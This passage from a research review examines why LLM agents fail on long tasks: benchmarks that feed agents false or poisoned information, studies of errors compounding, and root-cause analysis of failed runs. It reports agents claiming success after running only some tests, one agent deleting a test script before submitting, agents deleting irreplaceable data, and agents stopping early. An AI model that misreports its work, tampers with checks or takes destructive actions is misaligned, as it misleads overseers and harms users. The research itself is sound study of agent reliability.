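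The benchmark has 55 such cases in 11 scenarios, each with a true state, a correct path, a false path and a way to tell them apart. According to EnvTrustBench's *Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale*, the false information can reach the agent through:

- stored material that someone has altered
- manipulated feedback from a program
- facts that are out of date
- the agent's own notes based on false information
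- files that the agent can run

Sheng and colleagues ran each case five times with each of 14 combinations of model and harness. Agents took the false path in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83.3%. The rate for each combination ranged from 55.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code to 96.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw.

Even the best combination's results varied widely between scenarios. It never took the false path in a database migration scenario, but always did when choosing between sources for a billing ledger. In a migration run the researchers examined closely, Claude read a downloaded script, found that running it would overwrite the migration decision, and checked the authoritative records first.

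Sheng and colleagues describe the cases as stress tests and warn against reading 83.3% as a real-world failure rate. One reason for caution is that the system used the results of each round of runs to guide the next set of cases, which may have steered it towards claims that fool agents.

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* reported much better results from a different test. It took successful runs on a set of research questions, replaced one important tool result with a corrupted version, and let the agent continue with uncorrupted tools. Across 3,175 runs with three models, the agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that were judged, mostly without mentioning the conflicting tool results.

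The two results are compatible. An agent answering a research question can find the correct fact in a later search and revise its answer before replying, but once an agent uploads a payment report to the wrong address, EnvTrustBench counts that as a failure. The chance to recover from bad information probably matters as much as the ability to detect it.

### From simulated cases to real work

The designers of these tests decide how often something is wrong. Half of the tasks in *AgentAbstain* call for restraint, Gloaguen and colleagues' main test contains only bugs that are already fixed, and every EnvTrustBench case contains a misleading claim. This makes rare failures easy to study, but the resulting percentages don't measure rates of harm.

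Suppose that only 20 in 1,000 requests in real work call for restraint. An agent that matched the average results in *AgentAbstain* would mishandle about 8 of those 20 and about 190 of the other 980. A company might then see mostly unfinished work and few wrongful actions, although the wrongful actions could do more harm. The proportion of requests that call for restraint probably varies between workplaces. Gloaguen and colleagues cite earlier research in which duplicates made up as many as 49% of bug reports, so unneeded repairs may be an everyday problem for some coding agents.

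Simulated records are also tidier than real ones. In SafeActBench, the records and policies are fictional, and each case comes with a fixed list of the facts that matter. In a real company, an employee may know that a certain database is always a day behind, or that a colleague checked the customer's account that morning, and neither fact may be in any record the agent can read. Real companies may also have safeguards, such as a payment system that refuses ineligible refunds or a manager who reviews large transfers. A premature call would do no harm there, but the same agent could lose money at a company that relies on it to do the checking.

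## Experiments that lengthen a task or plant errors in its history

When an agent fails near the end of a long task, the record of the run rarely shows why. The last steps may have been harder, the context may have grown too long, or an earlier mistake may have caused later ones. To separate these causes, researchers build tasks where they can vary one thing at a time, such as the number of steps or the share of wrong answers in the history.

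### A running sum

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which length is almost the only difficulty. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. Each turn names one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. The model needs no outside knowledge, and it doesn't have to plan because each turn specifies what to do next.

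All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, the chance that even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had gotten every total right fell below 50%. At a constant per-step accuracy of 99%, the pⁿ formula predicts that this drop would take 69 turns. The models answered without writing out any reasoning first.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn relative to the previous answer, so the decline doesn't come from wrong totals being carried forward. If the model has wrongly reported 40 and the next number is 7, an answer of 47 counts as correct.

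To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with prepared histories of equal length but with different shares of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect when the history was correct, but they too became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

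A model makes more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in its context, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Earlier answers are easy to ignore in this task because the dictionary and all the earlier words are still in the prompt, so the model can recompute the total. An agent whose earlier tool result was wrong may have no such record to go back to.

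Reasoning also let models do many more additions in a single reply. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and large models that answered without reasoning first could add no more than six. GPT-5's result corresponds to a per-step accuracy of about 99.99%. Sinha and colleagues presented the work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in April 2026, but they tested models from 2025 or earlier.

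### Old errors and new ones

A planted error can also persist without causing any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a list of 400 records without reasoning and number each one. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one of the model's own record numbers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct number came before each message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

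When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the numbering went wrong in every run, although the model's accuracy on the current record hardly changed. Extra context can therefore disrupt a value the agent has to carry forward, even if the agent still handles each new item well.

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, tested planted failures in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In ordinary runs, Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.1% of the time when it made no invalid moves, but 6.7% when failed moves and their error messages filled at least 40% of the history. Task difficulty could explain this gap, because the model makes more failed moves and succeeds less often on harder tasks.

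The researchers therefore stopped runs partway, inserted failed moves that had changed nothing in the simulated house, and let the model continue with the same number of moves left. Three inserted failures lowered success by 8.2 to 8.8 percentage points, while three neutral turns of the same length lowered it by 5.6 to 5.9 points. So about two thirds of the drop came from the extra text, and a third from the text being about failures. Across all the comparisons, failures lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. This effect is much smaller than the 33-point gap in ordinary runs, most of which probably has other causes.

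### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao ran four preregistered experiments to test whether the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Each problem gives the model a starting number and two lists, a and b. At each step, the model multiplies its current number by the next entry in list a and adds the next entry in list b. The 24-step version of a problem is identical to the first 24 steps of its 48-step version, so those steps have the same correct answers.

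In each experiment, the model attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. Comparing results on the same problem at different lengths prevents differences in difficulty between problems from distorting the result. If length didn't matter, the model should do better on the longer version of some problems and worse on others by chance, with no overall tendency.

In the pilot experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. In the later experiments with this model, the drop was 9.5 to 14.0 points. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower when the task had 96 steps. Accuracy fell in both models even though they reasoned before answering.

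The longer version has longer lists in its prompt and also asks for more values. To separate their effects, Zhao also gave the models the long lists with an added sentence asking for only the first half of the values. Zhao used further runs with short lists to measure the effect of the added sentence.

| Change | Fall in accuracy, Qwen3-8B | Fall in accuracy, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the sentence | −3.3 points | 3.3 points |
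| Doubling the lists | 11.5 points | 16.9 points |
| Asking for all the values, without the sentence | 1.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Total | 9.5 points | 31.5 points |

The longer lists account for essentially all of the fall in Qwen3-8B and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, the effects of the other two changes could be due to chance. The lists added only 144 tokens (word fragments) to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far fewer than in most studies of long contexts. An agent sorting 48 charges might therefore make more mistakes on the first 24 than if it had received only those, even though all 48 would easily fit in its context.

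Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a problem as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24. The model's error rate returned to about that of a short task. Splitting a long task may therefore help if the intermediate result has been verified.

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, found a similar loss when they put unrelated questions in one prompt. Claude Opus 5 scored about 7 points lower on difficult science questions when it received ten at a time, although it had answered each one correctly in all three attempts when the question was asked alone. Across the models and question sets, the reasoning per question typically shrank to about 30% of its usual length at ten questions, and the questions that needed the most reasoning were affected most. Shorter reasoning can't fully explain Zhao's result, because Qwen3-8B wrote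 more per step on the longer problems.

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) found that accuracy fell slightly with about 20 to 100 items and collapsed with larger numbers. The number of items seemed to affect accuracy more than the length of the context did.

The newest models also do worse on longer tasks, though the evidence is less controlled. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which has models write code for 3D simulations, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex harness. The long and short sequences are different tasks, so the long ones may also be harder at each step.

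### How fast agents "rot"

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) makes the stronger claim that success falls geometrically with the number of steps, as in the pⁿ formula, and that every agent must therefore eventually fail. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models on four artificial tasks. In the task most like agent work, the model follows a hidden chain of links and must call a tool to discover each one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with chains of two or four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% with sixteen. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 100% with two links to 27% with sixteen.

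These results show a steep decline in older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, but they don't establish a precise curve. The scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 trials per length, and some scores rise with length. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, succeeded in 7% of trials with four links and 33% with sixteen.

Mittal's projections for real work are not reliable. Mittal reports an average per-step reliability of 0.61, without explaining how to calculate it from the runs, and projects 42% success over 8 steps and 24% over 100. But multiplying 0.61 for each step gives about 2% over 8 steps and practically zero over 100. The published numbers could result from averaging over models and tasks of very different reliability, since nearly all the successes at 100 steps would come from the easiest combinations. In that case, the projections describe the mix of tests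 in the study, and no single reliability figure can predict success in other work.

The study's own data also conflict with a constant error rate, because average accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Self-conditioning could have caused this drop, but so could wrong values carried forward into later answers.

Mittal also found that success declined faster when the harness kept only a shortened history, and concluded that the number of steps matters more than the length of the context. But when Sinha and colleagues made a similar change, giving models only the most recent turns, the models did better. The results probably differ because of what the shortened history omits. Cutting the context can remove earlier mistakes, but it can also remove facts the task still needs. A running sum needs only the latest total, while other tasks may need information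 from much earlier.

### How one failed call becomes many

Repeating a failed call is sometimes right. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) distinguishes temporary failures, after which the agent should repeat the call, from errors that name a wrong value, after which it should correct the call because repeating it would produce the same error.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested why models repeat failed calls, using six small models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Given four possible next calls, the models assigned the failing one a probability of 0.06 before it was tried and 0.54 after the harness had recorded the call and its error message. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the increase, so the models were mostly copying the earlier call rather than misunderstanding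 the error.

This explains how a loop can start. The harness records the failed call, which makes the same call more likely, and each repeat adds another copy to the context. If the probability of a repeat stayed at 0.54 after each attempt, the agent would repeat a failed call 1.2 times on average, compared with 0.06 times at the original probability. The real number may be lower, because an agent can choose from more than four calls. When Gumaan had the models write their most likely next call, it was an exact repeat in 19% of cases.

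Telling the models not to repeat the failed call didn't help. Deleting the failed call made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it restored the context that had led to the mistake. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

Some, but not all, larger models get into such loops too. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that choose one call at a time with agents that write a complete plan and revise it only when a call fails. The agents had to look up facts in databases or on Wikipedia. The table shows the share of tasks in which an agent repeated a call with the same arguments.

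| Model and task set | One call at a time | Complete plan first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, GrailQA (database) | 29.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GraphQ (database) | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 45.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HotpotQA with poor search | 66.9% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, HotpotQA | 39.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, HotpotQA | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 0.4% | 1.5% |

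The high rates come from Gemini 3 Flash and, on one task set, GPT-5-mini. In nearly all the other combinations of model and task set, agents making one call at a time repeated a call in less than 4% of tasks. The measure counts every identical call, whether or not the earlier one had failed.

In one run with poor search, Gemini 3 Flash tried to find out whether the director John Schlesinger was also a writer and producer. After three differently worded searches failed, it repeated the third exactly. When it had to write a complete plan, it moved on to the other director in the question and reworded its searches. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to plan the rest of the task makes the model reconsider its approach, whereas an agent choosing only the next call can easily repeat the last one.

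Working one call at a time doesn't always lower accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash answered 84.5% of the GrailQA questions correctly with a complete plan and 69.1% one call at a time, but GPT-5-mini's accuracy on HotpotQA was about the same either way. For GPT-5-mini, the main effect of working one call at a time was that it had to process nearly twice as much input text.

Planning everything first could be dangerous if the plan includes consequential actions. The agents in this experiment reconsidered their plans only when a call failed. In the refund task, an eligibility check that returns "not eligible" is still a successful call, so an agent that follows this rule could issue the refund anyway unless its plan allowed for that answer.

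### Errors that persist outside the context

Most of these experiments use tasks, such as keeping a running total, in which nothing outside the context changes. That makes it possible to isolate a cause, but it leaves out much of the harm an agent's mistakes can do, such as sending money to the wrong account. The model also has little opportunity to repair its mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues' measure of task success doesn't give credit for corrections. The error rates therefore can't be applied directly to an agent that issues refunds.

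In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on tasks that do have stored state. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and stopped each run just after an agent had changed some data. They then independently varied whether the change was really in the database and whether the tool's message reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 took over and tried to finish the task. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

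| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

Both models did better when the message was true. A false report of success lowered performance by 17 points, presumably because the agent treated that part of the job as done. A false report of failure lowered it by 11 points, and in a payment system it could lead an agent to pay twice.

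In a second experiment, an agent had stored a wrong value while filling in a grid, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. When Pakhomov and colleagues added a note identifying the mistake and giving the correct value, the next model correctly filled in 66% of the remaining entries they tracked, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. When they rewrote the history as though the agent had stored the correct value, the score fell from 50% to 44%, even though the model could again see the correct value.

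A history without errors improved accuracy in the running-sum task but made results worse here, because the wrong value was still in the grid and the history no longer showed it. A harness that summarises or tidies a long history could cause the same problem if it leaves out an uncorrected mistake.

The researchers created these mismatches deliberately, so the experiments don't show how often they occur. In AppWorld, every successful change in the original runs was in the database. But silent failures were common in the grid task. Of the 1,074 runs the agent declared finished, 393 still contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as stored.

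A single false record can also lead to harmful actions. *StateWise* (2026) changed one entry in an agent's memory and nothing else in the task. Across 150 cases, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 42.7%. Deleting the false entry reduced the harm, but the agent then lacked information it needed to finish the task.

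## Step-by-step analysis of long runs that failed

Researchers can plant an error to see what it does, but to learn which mistakes agents make on their own, they read the trajectories of finished runs step by step. They look for the root mistake, which is the first error that set the run on a course to failure. They have to distinguish it from errors the agent repaired and from later errors it caused.

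### How researchers label a run

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. The software and terminal runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200. A step consists of the model's stated reasoning, its action and the result. It counts as a mistake if it meets three conditions:

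- The agent commits to a decision that changes the state of the task, rather than just reading something.
- The decision is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time.
- It leads the task away from any path that could still solve it.

Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Language models then sorted the mistakes into types and judged whether each was new or resulted from an earlier one. Two of these models agreed fairly well on the ten broad families of mistake (0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on the 88 detailed categories (0.30). Only the broad results are therefore reliable enough to use.

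This definition makes skipped calls hard to see. If an agent never looks up whether a charge is eligible for a refund, the annotators have no step to label and can only mark the refund that follows. Unnecessary look-ups don't count as mistakes at all.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in each of 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks: the error that decided the result, the point after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the runs had reached the first point by about step 7, the second by about step 12 and the third by about step 16. The second point shows only that the agent did not recover after it, and the agent might still have been able to.

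### One failed run from start to finish

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes the full record of a failed run by Claude Sonnet 4 on the paper's benchmark, Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks in 32 applications such as email, spreadsheets and online shops. The user asked the agent to find the best of ten saved versions of a model, upload it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and complete a README file with its test results. The README depended on images stored in a separate folder.

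1. The agent lists the files in its workspace, including the folder of figures, and reads the README.
2. It finds no stored results, so it tests all ten versions. The last one scores highest, but three of its fifteen test scores are missing because of errors.
3. The agent reads the faulty test programs. The harness rejects its first command for getting the missing scores, and a second method works.
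4. It creates a folder for the upload and copies in the model's files and the completed README, but not the figures.
5. The first upload fails because the site can't find the repository. The agent adds the account name, and the second upload succeeds.
6. To check the upload, it lists the files in its own local folder and rereads the start of the README there. It then declares the task complete.

The run failed after 47 calls because the images were missing. The agent had got past every error that produced a message, but nothing alerted it to the missing images. Its final check only confirmed that the incomplete folder contained what the agent had put there, so it couldn't reveal the problem.

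The root mistake is hard to identify. One annotator might choose the copying in step 4. Another might choose the upload, since the agent could still have added the figures before that. A third might choose the declaration that ended the run, since another upload would have fixed the problem.

### What starts a failure

In Rahman and colleagues' data, the mistakes that start failures differ from the most common ones overall. Errors of reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes and 35% of all mistakes. Errors in the actions themselves, such as invalid commands and repeated calls, made up 24% of first mistakes but 45% of all mistakes. The main judge considered only 35% of the action errors to be new, compared with 69% of the reasoning errors. A developer who fixes the most frequent error type may therefore leave the cause of many failures in place.

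Several categories of reasoning error amount to skipped calls, including assuming something untrue about the code and acting without gathering the necessary evidence. A look-up might have prevented either mistake.

First mistakes come later in some tasks than in others. On Terminal-Bench, Rahman and colleagues put the median first mistake at about step 7, as did Zhao and colleagues, but the two studies used the same benchmark and several of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In software repair, the median was about step 14, and the median failed run had only 23 steps.

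A first mistake doesn't always ruin a run either. Agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs with a labelled mistake, and 44% of the successful software runs contained one. Recovery depended heavily on the type of work, and hardly at all on whether the agent's reasoning acknowledged the mistake:

| Type of work | Solved after noticing the mistake | Solved without noticing it |
|---|---|---|
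| Software repair | 76% | 76% |
| Terminal tasks | 18% | 16% |

Rahman and colleagues suggest that software agents recover because failing tests and error messages lead them to a fix even when they don't spot the mistake through their own reasoning. The researchers call their recovery findings directional because the samples are smaller.

### Why wrong steps cluster

A step is more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. In software repair, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In the terminal tasks (labeled "computer use" in the study), the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

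Some of this clustering is surely cause and effect. An agent that has misdiagnosed a bug will probably edit the wrong file next, and self-conditioning may add further errors. But wrong steps would also cluster if some runs were harder than others. Suppose 90% of steps belong to easy runs, where 1% of steps go wrong, and 10% belong to hard runs, where 50% go wrong. Suppose also that, within each run, whether a step goes wrong doesn't depend on the step before.

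| Previous step | Chance that the next step is wrong |
|---|---|
| Correct | 3.6% |
| Wrong | 43% |

These made-up runs produce nearly the same gap as the real software runs, although no error in them causes another. In them, a wrong step only indicates that the run is probably hard. Real runs also seem to differ in difficulty, since all the wrong steps in the software and terminal data came from 45% of the runs. The labels may add to the clustering, because an annotator who marks a decision as wrong is likely to do the same for the steps that carry it out.

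The step-to-step figures are therefore useful for prediction. An operator who sees one wrong step has good reason to look for more. But the figures don't show how many later errors the first one caused. To measure that, researchers would have to restart the same run with the mistake corrected.

### Runs that end looking correct

Rahman and colleagues call a failed run silent if its last step is labelled correct. About 84% of failed software and terminal runs were silent.

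That figure includes runs in which the annotators marked no step as wrong, because these count as silent automatically. They make up about 43% of all failed runs. Rahman and colleagues interpret them as failures that built up gradually, but some may contain mistakes that the annotators missed, or may have failed because of a faulty test or the harness. The published counts imply that roughly 70% of failed software and terminal runs with at least one marked mistake ended on a correct step. A last step that only reads a file can't count as a mistake, so a run can end silently without the agent telling the user that it succeeded.

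*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) provides more direct evidence of false reassurance from 150 coding sessions in the Claude Code harness. In 61 of them (40.7%), the agent ran only some of the tests but reported overall success. The bug was still unfixed in 25 of those 61 sessions. In the rest, the report was correct by luck, as when an agent issues a refund without checking eligibility and the customer happens to be eligible.

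An agent may do damage even in a run that passes its test. Rahman and colleagues used language models as judges to search all the runs for unsafe actions, and the main judge found 65. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. In one run, the disk was full, so the agent deleted the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the run still counted as solved.

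Irreversible, destructive actions were rare in solved runs, occurring in between 3 and 14 of roughly 1,150, depending on the judge. The annotators had labelled 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps, presumably because those actions did not lead the agent away from solving the task. Labelling steps by whether they make progress towards a goal can therefore miss harm they do to other things.

### When error messages help

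If silent failures are so damaging, an agent that gets many error messages may not fail more often than one that gets few. Li and colleagues compared 17 models on Toolathlon and found no significant correlation between a model's success rate and how often its tool calls returned errors. The best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks.

They suggest that an agent can learn how a tool works from error messages. In the Hugging Face run, the agent learned from the failed upload that the repository's name needed an account name. An error message like this also arrives before the agent has used the result in later steps, whereas a silent failure gives no warning.

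Tool errors may still be harmful despite this finding, since a moderate correlation could easily go undetected with only 17 models. When Li and colleagues compared runs by the same model, most models did worse in runs that contained tool errors, and GPT-5 showed the largest drop. The runs with errors may have been on harder tasks, so this comparison can't show that the errors caused the failures. Calls to tools that don't exist seemed more closely related to low scores, and the leading models made few of them.

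An error message also helps only if the agent responds to it. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) collected runs in which coding agents tested a repair, received output showing that the bug was still there, and submitted the repair anyway. One agent deleted the test script before submitting. Ignoring errors in this way may be uncommon in newer harnesses. In the 150 Claude Code sessions, only 2.7% of agents drew conclusions or claimed success despite a visible tool error. Far more reported a partial test run as complete.

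### Deviations in state-changing and read-only calls

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined whether some kinds of call matter more for success than others. They used airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and compared each run with a successful reference run of the same task. They counted how many more or fewer state-changing calls each run contained than its reference, and did the same for read-only calls. They then estimated how each difference related to the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

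The table shows the number by which the odds are multiplied for each extra or missing call. A value of 1 means no relationship.

| Model and tasks | State-changing call | Read-only call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking, retail | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-Thinking, airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, retail | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |

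If Claude has an 80% chance of success on an airline task, one state-changing call too many or too few reduces that chance to 14%. One read-only call too many or too few reduces it to 76%. State-changing calls made up only 14% to 18% of all steps.

This result is partly due to the benchmark, which grades the final state of the database. A run with one extra cancellation will therefore nearly always fail, whereas an extra search doesn't change the database. The method also counts calls without checking what they did, so an agent that cancels the wrong booking shows no deviation because it made the right number of state-changing calls.

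Skipping a look-up may still be unsafe, even though read-only calls had a small effect. The method treats a missing look-up and an extra one as the same deviation, although the first may be a skipped check and the second a harmless repetition. A skipped check can also lead to a wrong state-changing call, and the analysis then attributes the failure to that call.

Cuadron and colleagues therefore propose a safeguard that focuses on state-changing calls. Before each one, a helper model reminds the agent of the relevant rules, describes the planned action in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. It also summarises earlier parts of the conversation and brings back only the relevant ones. In their example, a customer asks to change a flight on a ticket that doesn't allow changes. Without the safeguard, the agent changes the flight, for $100 more. With only the reminder, it follows the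 rule but cancels the booking, which the customer didn't want. With the confirmation step as well, it asks before cancelling, and the customer keeps the flight.

On a corrected version of the airline tasks, the safeguard raised success from 58.5% to 78.2% for Qwen3-Thinking, from 72.1% to 80.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 78.9% to 82.0% for GPT-5. On the corrected retail tasks, Qwen gained 10.8 points and GPT-5 gained 1.6, while Claude lost 1.3. For Qwen on the airline tasks, the reminder and the confirmation each added about 10 points alone, and together they added about 20.

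The confirmations came from Claude Sonnet 4, which simulated a user and had instructions about what that user wanted. A busy customer might approve a wrong action without reading the description, so the gains could be smaller in practice.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the benchmark's tasks because many were faulty. One official solution exchanged an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. The instructions lacked necessary detail in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. Someone looking for the root mistake in a failed run on such a task may blame the agent for an error in the benchmark.

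### Misread results and early stopping

Some agents make the right call and then misuse the answer. Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FAMA*, studied this in simulated customer service with four Qwen models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. Four language-model judges read each failed run, and each looked for a single type of failure:

- breaking one of the company's rules
- taking the wrong information from a complex tool result
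- misreading or inventing something in the conversation
- stopping before fulfilling the whole request

Another model then read the judges' findings and the full trajectory and chose the main cause, taking into account which mistakes the agent had recovered from. All four models had serious trouble following company rules and interpreting the conversation correctly. Saeidi and colleagues observed that agents receive the rules at the start but tended to stop using them as conversations grew longer. Repeating a look-up wouldn't solve this, because the rules are already in the context.

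Based on this diagnosis, the researchers gave each agent only the helpers that matched its common failures, such as a memory of the user's requests or an extract of the relevant rules. This raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on the airline tasks from 27.6% with ordinary tool calling to 37.6%, compared with 30.0% for an earlier system with a fixed set of helpers. But Qwen3-32B completed 26.8% of the airline tasks with the chosen helpers, compared with 30.4% with a simple prompt to alternate between reasoning and acting. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, since the researchers seem to have chosen the helpers from failures on the same tasks they used for the test.

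Toolathlon has clear examples of agents stopping early. One task required a separate spreadsheet page of hit songs for each year of the 1940s. Grok Code Fast 1 completed 1940, said the same steps would work for the other nine years, and ended the run after 66 of its 100 allowed turns. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4 was supposed to transfer every task in a software project to a shared list, but the list ended up with 91 entries instead of 116. Unfinished work like this produces no error message, because the agent never makes the calls that could return one.

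### How reliably anyone can find the root mistake

All these findings depend on people or models identifying the right step. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 recorded steps. It defines the root of a failure as the earliest step that introduces a decisive error still unrepaired when the run ends. In half of the runs, at least 48 more steps followed the root.

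In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as if they were totals for a two-night stay. The annotators marked step 73, where the misreading began. The agent later checked the plan and corrected an error in the food and activity budget, but left the hotel total unchanged. Someone reading only the end of the record would see that the plan had passed its checks and could miss the hotel error.

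Language models rarely found the marked step. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the best of five existing methods identified the exact step in 13.2% of runs, and Zhang and colleagues' method did so in 24.1%. Their method summarises the record in segments, uses the summaries to select suspicious steps, and then rereads the original text of those steps. It also checks whether the error was already present in an earlier instruction from one agent to another. Stronger models helped only a little. On a sample of 200 runs, the method found the exact step in 27.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3.

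People found the task difficult too. When two annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of cases, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts resolved the disagreements, and the researchers removed 60 of the 1,200 reviewed runs because the labels were ambiguous or poorly supported. A model that misses the reference step may therefore have chosen a step that a careful person would also choose.

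The other studies report better agreement, with scores of 0.73 for the first mistake in Rahman and colleagues' data and 0.78 to 0.94 for the various labels in Zhao and colleagues' data. Their runs were much shorter, which probably made them easier to annotate. But Zhao and colleagues' annotators started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, and Rahman and colleagues' annotators could see a model's suggestions for at least the science runs. Two people who start from the same suggestion may agree more often without being more accurate. In LongRCA Bench, the model supplied only factual summaries and did not suggest a root.

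Broad patterns, such as reasoning errors being more common among first mistakes, can hold despite considerable disagreement about individual steps. A claim that one step caused a particular run to fail is much less certain.

### Choosing among finished runs

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether their labels could make agents more reliable. Six leading models located the exact first mistake in at most 26.8% of the failed software runs and 32.3% of the failed terminal runs, so the researchers trained a small model of 4 billion parameters, called Scout, to label each step of a run as correct or incorrect. Scout received a high training reward only if it both caught mistakes and avoided flagging correct steps. Otherwise, a model could score well on runs with few mistakes by labeling every step as correct.

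Agents attempt each task several times. Scout estimates how likely each finished attempt is to be correct but doesn't repair it, and the system keeps the attempt with the highest score.

| Benchmark | Single attempt | Attempt chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biological data) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

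The improvement on Terminal-Bench is about seven more tasks solved out of 89. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% as the selector on the same attempts. The single-attempt figure for SWE-bench is from Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best single agent, solved 76.8% in one attempt, so the gain over it is only 1.2 points.

This method suits work that an agent can do in separate copies of the environment, such as repairing code. If an agent issues refunds in a live system, five attempts could send the customer five refunds before Scout compares them. To prevent that, a checker would have to recognise the mistake from the steps so far and stop the agent before it makes the call. Rahman and colleagues propose using Scout this way, but they tested it only on finished runs.

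## Logs from agents in everyday use

People looking for the root mistake in a failed run read the calls as the model wrote them. But the software between the model and the receiving program sometimes alters a call, and the trajectory doesn't show what the program received. Researchers can use logs of everyday work to count how often this alteration happens. They can also measure things that benchmark designers fix in advance, such as how many actions are irreversible and how often a person oversees them.

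### From the written call to the executed action

In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) say a tool call has *intent-execution correspondence* if the action that runs is the one the call's text specifies under the rules in the tool's description. "Intent" here means the call the model wrote, not what the user wanted. If an agent requests a refund for the wrong charge and the tool refunds that charge, the call has still executed as intended.

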